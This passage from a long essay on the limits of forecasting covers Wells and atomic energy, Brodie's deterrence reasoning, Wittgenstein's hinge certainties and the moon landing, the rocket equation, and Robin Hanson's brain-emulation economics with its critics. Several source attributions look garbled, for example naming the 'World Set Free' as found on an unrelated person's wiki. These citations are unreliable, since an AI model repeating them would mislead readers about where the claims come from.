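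| Political result | World government | Sovereign states with atomic weapons |

Wells was right about the source of the energy, the attack from the air and the lingering radioactivity. In 1924 Winston Churchill asked whether a bomb no bigger than an orange might have the force of a thousand tons of cordite. Ornaverum's *world set free* reports that Churchill's biographer Graham Farmelo traces the image to Wells's novel. The plutonium core of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about nine centimetres across, the size of a large orange. It exploded with the force of some 21,000 tons of TNT, though the rest of the bomb weighed more than four tons.

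Rutherford knew far more about atoms than Wells or Churchill did. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". He had good reason, because splitting atoms in his laboratory took far more energy than it released. Physicists there had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each hit released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit for very small energies), more than thirty times the proton's own energy, but nearly all the protons missed. If each proton carried half a million electronvolts and one in a million hit, the physicists would use 500 billion electronvolts to release 17 million, and the actual hit rate was even lower.

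Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a newspaper report of the speech. According to *The World Set Free* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Rutherford's dismissal irritated him, and the answer came to him on a walk a few days later. It depended on the neutron, which physicists had discovered only the year before. If a neutron splits an atom and the atom releases two more neutrons, those split two atoms, which release four neutrons, and the number keeps doubling. After 80 doublings there are 2⁸⁰ neutrons, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford had assumed that physicists must supply every particle, but in a chain reaction they supply only the first.

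Szilard had read *The World Set Free* in 1932. *From The BBC* (2015) quotes him as writing that Wells had shown him "what the liberation of atomic energy on a large scale would mean". Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and tried to keep it secret because he remembered the novel. Wells's forecast therefore influenced one of the people who brought about the event it described, so the forecast and the event were not independent.

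Szilard spent years looking for an element that would sustain a chain reaction, without knowing which one would, if any. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was guarding his patent, that there was no longer any point in keeping the patent. That same week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing a paper on a puzzling result. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy. Over Christmas the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and must have split it many times without noticing.

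People therefore had the concept of an atomic bomb long before its invention, but not the concept of how to make one. MacIntyre could say that Wells's bomb was not radically new, because Wells added radium to an ordinary bomb much as Verne added machines to birds. That is fair, but it makes the exemption for inventions that are not radically new very large. Combining two familiar ideas was enough to foresee that atomic bombs could ruin cities such as Paris, even though the chain reaction may well have been radically new.

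Popper's argument fits Rutherford's case better. Rutherford's reasoning was sound for every reaction observed until then, but two chemists later observed a different one. Even Szilard, who had thought about the matter more than anyone, nearly gave up within days of that discovery. Whether and when somebody would release the energy was as hard to foresee as Popper said, and Wells's date of 1933 was a coincidence. But a careful reader of Soddy could have predicted in 1914 that armies would use the energy against cities *if* anyone found a way to release it quickly. That prediction required only Soddy's figures and some knowledge of what armies had done with earlier explosives.

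### World government or ordinary fear

Wells had expected atomic war to make people give up sovereign states. After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, many others hoped people would give them up without another war. Twelve days later Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, called for world government in an editorial, "Modern Man Is Obsolete". Albert Einstein wrote in an appeal in May 1946 that the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking".

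Einstein wrote in *The Atlantic* in November 1945 that powerful sovereign states were bound to go to war sooner or later. He thought this had been just as true before the bomb, which had only made war much more destructive. He therefore wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to commit their armed forces to a world government.

Einstein thought the old modes of thinking were inadequate, but his forecast relied on them a good deal. It combined one new fact, the power of the bomb, with a very old generalisation about great powers. The bomb's power is a reason to doubt that generalisation, since rulers had gone to war partly because they expected to come out of it better off, or at least alive.

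Bernard Brodie, a Yale political scientist who had written about sea power, began with this doubt, and his first reaction was like Cousins's. According to Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Brodie read the news from Hiroshima and told his wife that everything he had written was obsolete. By the following year, when he edited *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), he had decided to keep most of his assumptions. He still expected states to be selfish, to suspect one another, and to weigh the likely losses from a war before starting it.

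Brodie gave up the premise that a good defence could keep losses tolerable. On 28 August 1944, the English defences shot down 97 of the 101 German flying bombs that reached them. Brodie remarked that if the other four had been atomic bombs, Londoners would not have thought it a good day. If no defence was good enough, a country could protect itself only by making sure that it could hit back. He concluded that armed forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, would now have to exist mainly to avert them.

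This is ordinary means-end reasoning with a new number in it. Suppose that a government would gain *G* from a successful attack and lose *L* if the victim retaliated, and that the chance of retaliation is *p*. The attack is worth making only if

*G* > *p* × *L*

When *L* is about as large as *G*, a government that thinks retaliation unlikely may attack, but when *L* is a hundred times *G*, any chance of retaliation above one in a hundred makes the attack a bad bet. This assumes that the government's leaders make the calculation and that the victim's bombs survive the first strike. Brodie recognized that the bombs might not survive, and wanted the United States to prepare forces that could retaliate even after it had lost its cities.

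Brodie has the better record so far. There is no world government, and no two states with atomic weapons have fought a full-scale war against each other. He also expected other powers to be able to make bombs in quantity within five to ten years, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. He was less successful at predicting how many bombs governments would think it sensible to have. He argued that if 2,000 bombs were enough to wreck an enemy's economy, having 6,000 would make little difference, but the United States had more than 31,000 by the late 1960s.

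His reasoning also fails to explain why the United States did not use the bomb in Korea or Vietnam, against enemies who had none. The Soviet Union might have retaliated on their behalf, but in 1950 it had only a handful of bombs. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, the economist Thomas Schelling attributed much of this restraint to a taboo. People had come to regard any use of an atomic weapon, however small, as different in kind from the use of other bombs. Charles Taylor (1972) argued in *A Response to MacIntyre* that many human events are unpredictable because the way people interpret themselves helps make the events what they are. A small atomic bomb need not do more damage than a large raid with ordinary bombs, but generals and presidents made using one a different kind of act by treating it as such. Nobody could have predicted this in 1946 by weighing gains and losses.

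The bomb damaged the concept of victory more than other old concepts. Brodie wrote that he was not, for the moment, concerned with who would win the next atomic war. If the superpowers had destroyed each other's cities in the 1980s, a forecast that one of them would win might have been neither right nor wrong. "Victory" nearly stopped making sense, as counting coup had, but Brodie needed only "fear" and "retaliation," which applied as well as ever.

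Brodie is easy to admire in hindsight. MacIntyre describes a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg, which General Lee lost for the Confederates in 1863. A moderately good player can win the game with Lee's army, though he is surely a worse general than Lee, because he knows beforehand which units will arrive and where the fighting will stop. Lee did not know there would be a Battle of Gettysburg. Similarly, someone who applies Brodie's argument to the Cold War today knows that it had two main players. In 1946 nobody knew how many states would end up with bombs, and for a long time experts expected the number to be far higher than it turned out to be.

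### Kennedy's warning

President John F. Kennedy told a press conference on 21 March 1963 that he was haunted by the number of countries that might soon have nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. He said there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 unless the talks on banning nuclear tests succeeded.

By 1975, six or seven countries had nuclear weapons. China had tested a bomb in 1964, Israel had almost certainly built some, and India had exploded a device in 1974 that it called peaceful. Pakistan and North Korea have since joined them, bringing the total today to nine, which is still fewer than Kennedy feared there would be by 1970.

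He seems to have counted the countries that could build a bomb and assumed that many of them would. Common sense suggests that a state will want the most powerful weapon if it fears its neighbours and can afford one. Yet Canada, Japan and West Germany could all have built bombs and did not. Some of them relied on the American arsenal and may have thought that a bomb of their own would make them less safe.

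Kennedy's forecast was also conditional, and the condition was partly met. In August 1963 the three negotiating powers signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground, and in 1968 governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. A warning like this can lead people to prevent what it predicts. McDonough observes that capitalists could learn from Marx's books what was wrong with capitalism, change their practices and avoid the revolution he predicted. Kennedy, unlike Marx, wanted people to prove him wrong.

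There is some evidence that efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons worked. Sweden abandoned a weapons programme in the 1960s, and American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan in the following decade. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. But these few cases do not account for all the countries that were expected to have the bomb by 1975 and didn't, some of which may never have wanted it. We cannot know how many would have built one without the treaties.

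### What survival can prove

Nobody has used an atomic weapon in war since August 1945, which shows that some of the alarmed forecasters were wrong, though not all of them. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow warned that nuclear war was certain within ten years if the arms race continued. The arms race continued, and no nuclear war had occurred by 1970. Einstein declined to say when the war would come, so no number of years without one can refute him, which is something of a weakness in his forecast.

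Most alarmed people probably thought that the yearly risk was modest but intolerable if it continued. The absence of nuclear war is much weaker evidence against their view. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year and that the years are independent. It has been 77 years since 1949, when a second country had the bomb.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of none in 77 years |
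|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.03 per cent |

The years without nuclear war since 1949 are strong evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year and all but rule out 10 per cent. They hardly help distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent. Someone who thought those two figures equally likely in 1949 should still give the higher one about a one in three chance. Yet a risk of 1 per cent a year means a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years, which would justify a good deal of alarm. The real risk has not been constant. Much of it was probably concentrated in a few weeks, such as during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, so the number of years without war overstates how often war was a serious risk.

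Survivors also see a biased sample. Anyone who looks back will find no war that killed everybody, however likely one was. This bias matters less for wars that would leave many people alive. Einstein, for example, thought an atomic war might kill two thirds of humanity and leave the rest to start again.

Near misses are more informative. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was not certain, but he thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov used the same kind of common sense as Brodie, and it was chance that he was on duty. MacIntyre includes pure chance among the things that make human affairs unpredictable, such as the molehill that tripped King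 William III's horse and led to his death.

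## Wittgenstein's certainty that no one had been on the moon

Rutherford had laboratory results to support his doubts about atomic power. Most of what people take for granted has no such support, because it never occurs to anyone to check it. The philosophers G. E. Moore and Ludwig Wittgenstein disagreed about what kind of certainty people have in these assumptions. Wittgenstein's examples included the belief that nobody had been on the moon. His notes on the subject came out in 1969, the year of the first moon landing.

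### Moore's list

In *A Defence of Common Sense* (1925), Moore listed things he said he knew for certain, though they might seem too obvious to state. He had a living body, which had once been much smaller. The earth had existed for many years before he was born. His mantelpiece was nearer to him than his bookcase. And ever since its birth, his body had been "either in contact with or not far from the surface of the earth".

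Moore also said that large numbers of other people had never been far from the earth, but he was careful not to say it about everyone, so the moon landing did not make his list false. He died in 1958 without having been far from the earth, and so have large numbers of people since. *Conocimiento, certeza, dudas y viajes a la Luna* (Gamero, 2018) attributes to both philosophers the certainty that no human being had left the earth for the moon. Wittgenstein was certain of this, but Moore's list does not include it.

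### Hinges and the riverbed

Wittgenstein discussed Moore's essay with his former pupil Norman Malcolm on a visit to the United States in 1949. He then wrote notes on it, with a long interruption for illness, until two days before his death in April 1951. P. M. S. Hacker, who edited a new version of Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* (2025), objects that the first edition made these notes, which are closer to a first draft, look like a finished treatise.

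Wittgenstein agreed that nobody in Moore's position could doubt such things, but he denied that Moore *knew* them. In his view, as Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard explain in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, people know something when they can give grounds for it and could have made sure of it. A man who wakes up in hospital with both arms bandaged can find out whether he still has two hands. But when Moore held up a hand in a lecture to prove that the outside world exists, he could not find out that it was a hand, because any evidence he offered would have been no more certain than that it was a hand.

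Wittgenstein thought people hold such statements fixed in order to test others. He wrote, "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put", and philosophers now call these certainties *hinges*. Coliva (2022), in *What Anti-realism About Hinges Could Possibly Be*, takes from him the example of a geologist, who can use fossils to work out the earth's age only if she takes for granted that the earth has existed for a long time. If she seriously wondered whether it had appeared recently with the fossils already in it, no fossil could help her decide.

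Hinges can change. In a passage that Wright (2004) quotes in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, Wittgenstein compares hinges to a riverbed and ordinary factual beliefs to the water. The bed can shift as well as the water, and he saw no sharp division between the two movements. A belief can harden into a hinge or become fluid again. For example, people once looked for evidence that the earth is round, but a navigator whose instruments implied that it was flat would now send them for repair. Wittgenstein added that the river's bank is partly sand, which the water washes away or deposits, and partly hard rock, which changes imperceptibly or not at all.

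### Could a rocket reach the moon?

Wittgenstein wrote section 108 of the book in the spring or summer of 1950. In it he said it was certain that nobody had ever been on the moon. No reasonable person had seriously reported a visit, and "our whole system of physics forbids us to believe it". Anyone who claimed to have gone would have to explain how he had overcome gravity and lived without an atmosphere. Later that year Wittgenstein wrote that we all believe it is impossible to get to the moon, and that if other people think it possible, "they are wrong and we know it".

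*A quick look at On Certainty* (2010) suggests that Wittgenstein was "just being willfully ignorant" in section 108. This is too harsh. He was wrong about the physics, but he was right that nobody had been on the moon by 1950, and no later event could change that.

The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the necessary calculation in 1903. A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backward, so it needs no air to push against. If it throws out 1 per cent of its mass, it gains about 1 per cent of the exhaust's speed. It is then slightly lighter, so the next kilogram of exhaust adds slightly more. The sum of all these gains is

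Δv = u × ln(M / m)

where Δv is the rocket's total gain in speed, u is the speed of the exhaust, M and m are the rocket's mass before and after it burns its fuel, and ln is the natural logarithm. To escape from the earth, a rocket needs to gain about 11.2 kilometres per second. Hydrogen burning in oxygen, which Tsiolkovsky suggested as a fuel, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.2 kilometres per second, so

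M / m = e^(11.2 / 4.2) ≈ 14

For every ton that escapes, the rocket must weigh about 14 tons on the ground. The result depends heavily on the fuel.

| Exhaust speed (km per second) | Roughly what produces it | Starting mass for each ton that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A very good gunpowder rocket | 73,000 tons |
| 2.1 | The German V-2 rocket of 1944 | 207 tons |
| 4.2 | Hydrogen and oxygen | 14 tons |

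Someone who imagined going to the moon in a giant firework had good reason to laugh, but hydrogen and oxygen made the journey possible, though still very difficult. The calculation ignores air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb, and it counts the empty fuel tanks as part of the ton that escapes. To carry less empty tank weight, engineers build rockets in stages and drop each stage when its tanks are empty. Landing on the moon and coming back takes much more fuel. The rocket that launched the first moon landing weighed nearly 3,000 tons, and the capsule that brought the astronauts home weighed about five.

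Wittgenstein's question about the atmosphere had an easier answer. Divers and the crews of high-flying bombers already took their air with them.

Wittgenstein was better placed than most philosophers to see this, having studied aeronautics in Manchester as a young man and patented a propeller driven by jets at the tips of its blades. In his defence, he began section 108 with the words "If we are thinking within our system", so he could be read as only describing what educated people around him believed. But in that case their system contained a false belief about physics. Rutherford had a calculation that was sound for every atomic reaction then known, but Wittgenstein offered none, and he seems to have confused what engineers could not yet build with what the laws of nature rule out.

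### Did the landing prove a hinge false?

Moyal-Sharrock, who wrote the part about the moon in her book with Pritchard, sorts Wittgenstein's roughly 300 examples into four kinds of hinge. Linguistic hinges include 2 + 2 = 4. Personal hinges concern one person's life, as when Wittgenstein says he himself has never been on the moon. Local hinges belong to a particular community at a particular time, and universal hinges belong to all normal human beings.

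Moyal-Sharrock counts "No one was ever on the moon" as a local hinge. She denies that the moon landing proved it false, because she thinks hinges work as rules, and rules are neither true nor false. In her view, people dropped it as players might cancel a rule that no longer had any point.

This is hard to accept for anyone interested in forecasts. Someone who bet in 1950 that nobody would reach the moon by 1970 would have lost, and calling his belief a rule would not have changed that. "Moon", "reach" and "nobody" meant the same in 1970 as in 1950. The landing was therefore a structural break in what people could do, with hardly any conceptual change.

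Gamero says plainly that the statement became false, but she adds that people could only check this by relying on other certainties. She imagines a cousin who announces at a family lunch that he has been to the moon. His relatives would ask how he had paid for the trip and why he had put no photographs on Instagram. Even if they didn't believe him, they would be taking it for granted that there is an earth, a moon and a force of gravity. (One of Gamero's great-aunts has never believed in the moon landing, and is doubtful about dinosaurs too.)

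People now take the opposite belief for granted. Fortney (2019), in *Universal Hinges and the Bounds of Sense*, gives "People can walk on the moon" as a hinge for himself and probably everyone in his city, because they have heard others assume it since childhood, though it was not one for Descartes.

*Philosophy Rehinged?* (Glock, 2024) says that Wittgenstein thought hinges mark the limits of *meaningful* doubt, while Moore's approach suggests that they mark the limits of *reasonable* doubt. The moon example fits Moore's approach better. The British Interplanetary Society had published a design for a moon ship in 1939, and people who laughed at it understood the proposal but thought it unreasonable.

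### What the astronauts took for granted

The beliefs that failed in the 1960s were about what people had done or could do. Apollo 8 took three men around the moon in December 1968, so Moore's remark about staying close to the earth no longer held for everyone. After the moon landing the following July, people had to give up the belief that nobody had been on the moon and whatever remained of the belief that nobody could go.

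The landing relied on all four layers of common sense. The engineers used arithmetic and the laws of motion and gravity that Newton published in 1687. They assumed that a part which had worked in a test would not turn into something else overnight. The astronauts trusted hundreds of strangers to have done their jobs properly and expected the people in Houston to want them back alive.

Some everyday expectations fail on the moon. In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather there, and they landed together. Anyone who had only watched feathers fall on earth would have expected the hammer to land first. Physicists were not surprised. They knew that feathers fall slowly on earth only because of the air, and they could use this more general belief to predict where the everyday one would fail.

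The most encouraging part of the example for a forecaster is that she can know an assumption will stop holding, and even what will happen instead, if she knows what made it hold and has good reason to think that the underlying law will continue to hold. Yudkowsky's argument about foundation loss uses the same method, but he had no law as well tested as Newton's from which to predict what a superintelligence would do.

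### Losing many hinges at once

People had time to get used to the idea of going to the moon. The first satellite went up in 1957 and the first man in 1961, so by 1969 few people who had followed the news found the landing unintelligible. They also didn't have to give up many of their other beliefs to believe in it.

A singularity could affect many hinges at once. Suppose people could copy, store and restart minds. Wittgenstein was certain that anyone whose head is cut off is dead and will never live again, that every human being has forebears, and that he could not be wrong about an address where he had lived for months. All three certainties would become doubtful. A stored copy of the dead man might still be running, a new mind might have no ancestors, and somebody might have edited the memory of the address. The certainties would fail together because they all rest on the fact that each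 mind so far has depended on one living body that nobody could copy or edit.

The riverbed comparison allows for part of this. Wittgenstein wrote that the bed may return to a state of flux, and that when people's ways of using language change, so do their concepts and the meanings of words. The comparison therefore covers conceptual change as well as new facts. But Grayling, in *Wittgenstein on Scepticism and Certainty*, finds two views in *On Certainty* that are hard to reconcile. On one, the foundations of our beliefs are fixed, and on the other they vary between communities and periods. Only the second view allows all the hinges to be lost, and even then the comparison suggests that they would be lost gradually, with enough remaining at any time to support our other beliefs.

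Deep changes can also be sudden. *Shouldered In and Out of the Reality of Mortality* describes a father who realised that his one-year-old daughter would outlive him, and argues that such experiences go beyond the riverbed comparison. But his change of outlook left everyday facts unchanged. He could still find his way home, whereas someone who had lost most of his hinges might not be able to.

In the last weeks of his life, Wittgenstein considered more drastic changes. He asked what he would say if trees gradually turned into men and men into trees. He also wrote that doubting whether the person opposite him was his old friend would "drag everything with it and plunge it into chaos". Yet in a world of copied minds, people might often have this doubt about their friends. They could probably learn to live with it as long as they still had some way of resolving it, such as a register of copies,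 which they would then have to take for granted.

How many certainties people could lose at once depends on how many are impossible to give up. Moyal-Sharrock includes the finality of beheading among the universal hinges, the certainties she thinks nobody can give up. Fortney replies that someone who believed people could recover from being beheaded would be mistaken but would still make sense. He reserves "universal" for the certainties anyone needs in order to take part in conversation, such as that there is an external world and that other people exist.

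Fortney is surely right about beheading, since readers can easily follow a story in which a dead character wakes up in a new body. So a forecaster can at least describe a world without many of our present hinges. But Fortney's short list of universal hinges gives her very little to forecast with. For example, someone who knew only that the world and other people exist could not have worked out how much fuel a moon rocket needs.

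Tsiolkovsky relied on a different kind of belief, Newton's laws. Nobody needs them to hold a conversation, and most people who have ever lived never heard of them. But the laws did not depend on what anyone in 1903 thought possible, so the engineers of 1969 could still use his equation.

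## Economics applied to a world of machine minds

Tsiolkovsky could calculate the fuel for a moon rocket because Newton's laws apply on the moon as well as on earth. The economist Robin Hanson thinks economics will likewise apply to societies nobody has seen. He objected to Vinge's "opaque wall" in 1998, and in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) he tried to describe what lay behind it. He uses about 150,000 words to work out how a society of machine minds would live, including how it would cool its cities and why its workers would get up early. In the *Introduction* and first chapter, he notes that many people think it "simply impossible" to foresee the social effects of a technology that breaks existing trends, and he wrote the book partly to prove them wrong.

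### Changing one thing

Hanson assumes one new technology, brain emulation, and keeps everything else as unchanged as he can. To emulate a brain, someone scans it closely enough to record its cells and their connections, then builds a computer model that processes signals as the brain does. Hanson calls the result an em. It has the original person's memories and habits, and people can talk to it and persuade it to do useful work. He expects ems within roughly a century, and derives the consequences from what most specialists in physics, economics, sociology and other fields already accept. Where he has to fill in details, he picks the most likely or simplest assumption, such as competitive markets with little regulation.

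Brain emulation suits this method unusually well because an emulation, or "em", begins as a copy of a person, so ordinary knowledge about people applies to it from the start. To keep that knowledge applicable, Hanson also assumes that brains are too complicated to redesign usefully, apart from a limited number of small changes. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had argued that a superintelligence would rebuild the world from nothing and keep hardly anything human.

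### From cheap copies to low wages

Some invented figures illustrate the book's central argument. Suppose that the computer, electricity and cooling for one em cost £2 an hour, and that a good lawyer earns £100 an hour. Anyone who copies an em lawyer and rents the hardware to run it gains £98 an hour. Others do the same, and competition lowers the fee until it is close to £2 and copying is no longer profitable. A copy can start work at once because it remembers the original's legal training, whereas a human lawyer takes decades to raise and train.

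Hanson estimates that once a thousand different people had been scanned and were competing for jobs, wages would stay above the cost of the hardware but come within about a factor of four of it, or £8 in this example. Plumbers would earn about the same as lawyers, because both cost about the same to copy. Most ems would descend from the thousand or so people best suited to em work, and they would spend at least half their waking hours working.

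Ricardo expected wages to return to the cost of keeping a labourer alive. This failed in Britain partly because parents had fewer children as they grew richer. Ems (brain emulations) would multiply by copying, so a preference for small families would not slow their growth. Ricardo's theory, which the Industrial Revolution refuted, could therefore become true again. Hanson recognizes that governments could keep wages up by limiting copying, but he thinks this would take strong global coordination and a great deal of surveillance.

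His main estimates for the early em era are these:

| | Hanson's estimate |
|---|---|
| Number of ems | Many billions, perhaps trillions |
| Typical speed of thought | About 1,000 times human speed |
| Height of a robot body that suits a typical em | 2 millimetres |
| Time for the economy to double | About a month |
| Length of the era | A year or two |

An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. A typical em would experience each month as 83 years, so this growth would not seem fast to it. Ordinary humans could not compete with ems for jobs. Hanson expects them to live away from the em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments.

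Some familiar concepts would be harder to apply. An em with an afternoon's work to do could make a copy of itself, which Hanson calls a spur, to do the work and then end. He thinks the original would ask "Do I want to remember this?" and not "Should I die?" At any moment most ems would be spurs, so the size of the population depends on whether a copy that exists for an afternoon counts as an inhabitant. The argument about wages doesn't depend on this, because employers pay for hours of work regardless of how many people did them.

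### Would anything human be left?

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander liked the book and accepted most of its economics, but thought that competition would go further than Hanson allowed. He argued that an employer who could remove an em's interest in sex or its wandering thoughts would do so, and rivals would have to follow. He therefore expected ems to end up "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman".

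Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Alexander underrated how useful human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and a wandering mind sometimes finds a problem that nobody was looking for. People who focus only on their task often lose out to colleagues who are better at office politics. Hanson added that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding job, was the kind of person an em economy would copy.

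This is a good reply as long as nobody can alter brains very much. But a reader commented that a firm would switch to a modified em that did the same work with 10 per cent less computing power. Copies of that em could take over an industry, so whoever made the improvement could become very rich. Hanson's own economics therefore implies that people would have a strong motive to overcome the limit on redesign that his forecasts rely on.

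His colleague Bryan Caplan, who had admired Richter's forecasts of socialism, was much less impressed by Hanson's. In a review for Econlib (2016), he asked why firms would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life, and threaten them with pain or death to make them work. In another Econlib (2016) post, he argued that most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not either, and ems would begin as slaves. Owners could make a few dozen copies of a worker, see what the copies achieved when their lives depended on it, and hold every later copy to that standard.

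Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that most people in history were not slaves, and that research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for routine physical work. In *The Age of Em* he also argues that if ems earn barely more than they cost to run, owning one brings little profit. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that the research covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, built a bomb quickly.

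Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*, and Caplan said that about 80 per cent of what he found was wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson goes through Caplan's 23 quotations, sets four aside and counts 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 per cent. Six of the 12 arise because Caplan thinks ems would have no real personalities, and without those the figure falls to about 31 per cent. Ems don't exist, so the audit measures how far two economists in the same department agree, not the book's accuracy. But it shows how much of the book's detail depends on a single assumption about which people would be copied and how their owners would treat them.

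### Can an economy double every month?

Hanson has two arguments for his growth rate. The first starts from a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took equally long to make, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. An economy whose factories could make workers as well as machines might grow at a similar pace.

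The second argument extends a historical pattern. By Hanson's estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth was therefore 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, and about 67 times faster again under industry. If the next era speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy will double every three to twelve weeks. Hanson calls such predictions "clearly fantastic" and says they rest on only a few data points.

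Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from planning rules to shortages of raw materials, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate. When Hanson pointed out that people could have said the same before farming or industry, Caplan answered that he was "exercising common-sense skepticism" and that people should scoff at predictions of huge changes unless the evidence is overwhelming.

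Caplan's rule works nearly all the time, but it would have failed in 1750, when steady growth at the industrial rate would have sounded as absurd as Hanson's figure does now. That is a reason to give Hanson's figure more than the one-in-a-million chance Caplan gives it, but little reason to believe the figure, since a printer that can make its own parts still needs someone to mine the metal.

### The Lucas critique

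The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why a relation that has held for years can fail as soon as somebody relies on it. Governments at the time predicted the effects of new policies using statistical models built on the assumption that people would keep responding as they had in the past. Lucas objected that people's responses depend partly on the policy they expect.

Inflation and unemployment are the usual example. Suppose that, in percentages,

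unemployment = 5 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years people expect inflation of 2 per cent. Whenever it happens to reach 4 per cent, firms mistake the higher prices for higher demand and hire more workers, so unemployment falls from 5 per cent to 4. A statistician concludes, correctly, that two extra points of inflation have gone with one point less unemployment. The government then aims for 4 per cent inflation every year. People come to expect it, so firms no longer mistake higher prices for higher demand, and unemployment goes back to 5 per cent. The pattern in the statistician's data depended on people expecting 2 per cent inflation, and the new policy changed that expectation.

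Lucas's remedy was to base forecasts on things a policy does not change, such as what people want and how they can produce it. This is harder with ems, because they are a new way of producing things and, if Alexander or Caplan is right, employers would also choose what ems want.

Of Hanson's premises, the wage argument holds up best because it requires only that the law permit copying and that owners compete for profit. Like comparative advantage, it is a conditional claim, which leaves open whether its conditions will hold. The historical pattern of growth is a much weaker premise because it is a relation in past data with no agreed mechanism.

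Hanson's forecasts of ems' character are probably the most vulnerable. He expects ems to be married, religious and fond of early mornings because people like that tend to be more productive today. But married people may work harder because they have children to feed, and ems would have hardly any children, so the correlation could disappear in the em economy. Caplan's objection about workers who are free to quit has the same form, though he did not mention Lucas. He accused Hanson of "mechanically applying standard growth theory" to a case it was never designed for. Lucas recommended using theory in new situations, so he probably would not have objected to that, but he would have asked which parts of the theory the new situation did not change.

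Hanson argues that a singularity would leave human nature unchanged, but this is true only if brain emulation comes before other kinds of human-level AI. He guessed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulated minds, or ems, arrived. That order now looks wrong, because nobody has yet emulated a human brain, while other AI already solves open problems in mathematics. His argument about wages applies to any machine that can replace a worker and is cheap to copy, but his account of how ems would feel, worship and fall in love does not apply to machines that aren't copied from human minds.

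### Should anyone still save for retirement?

Hanson advised humans to hold wealth that does not depend on their wages. Others have suggested that wealth itself may stop mattering. heise online's *Investments are donations* reports that OpenAI told potential investors on its website that they could lose all their money and should think of an investment as a donation. One reason, quoted in NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*, was that OpenAI could not be sure "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can.) This warning applies the unpredictability thesis to money. Microsoft still invested $13.8 billion and now owns 27 per cent of the company, according to Fortune (2026).

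In January 2026 Elon Musk gave ordinary savers similar advice on a podcast. HousingWire quotes him as saying, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." He expected AI and robots to provide so much that everybody would have a "universal high income", though he added that this held if his predictions were true. Dean Anderson, founder of a New Zealand investment firm, called it poor advice in RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026). The columnist Allison Schrager replied that people save because they don't know what will happen.

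Her point is stronger than it may look, because a saver doesn't need to predict the singularity. Suppose a woman's savings would double in real terms by the time she retires, and a pound would then be worth one and a half times as much to her as it is now, because she would have no wage. If *p* is the chance that savings will still matter, a pound saved is worth 2 × 1.5 × *p*, or 3*p*, and a pound spent today is worth 1. She should save if *p* is more than one third. To persuade her not to save, Musk would have to convince her that there is more than a two-thirds chance that savings will be useless. If she saves and everyone turns out to be rich, she will have missed some holidays, which is a smaller loss than being poor in old age because she had wrongly believed him.

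### If capital does all the work

The calculation leaves out futures in which savings matter much more than they do today. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, described one at the end of 2025. It begins with the example of hammers. A third hammer is not much use to a person with two hands, so when the rich accumulate hammers, each one earns less and the workers who can use them earn more. In rich countries this has historically kept the share of income that goes to owners of capital between about 20 and 40 per cent. If robots can use the hammers, more capital no longer needs more workers. The owners' share then rises towards 100 per cent, and nothing in the economy pushes it back.

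Small differences between savers would then grow very large. Suppose two people each start with £1,000. One reinvests all the interest and the other spends half of it.

| Interest rate | All interest reinvested, after 20 years | Half reinvested, after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | £2,650 | £1,640 |
| 30 per cent | £190,000 | £16,400 |

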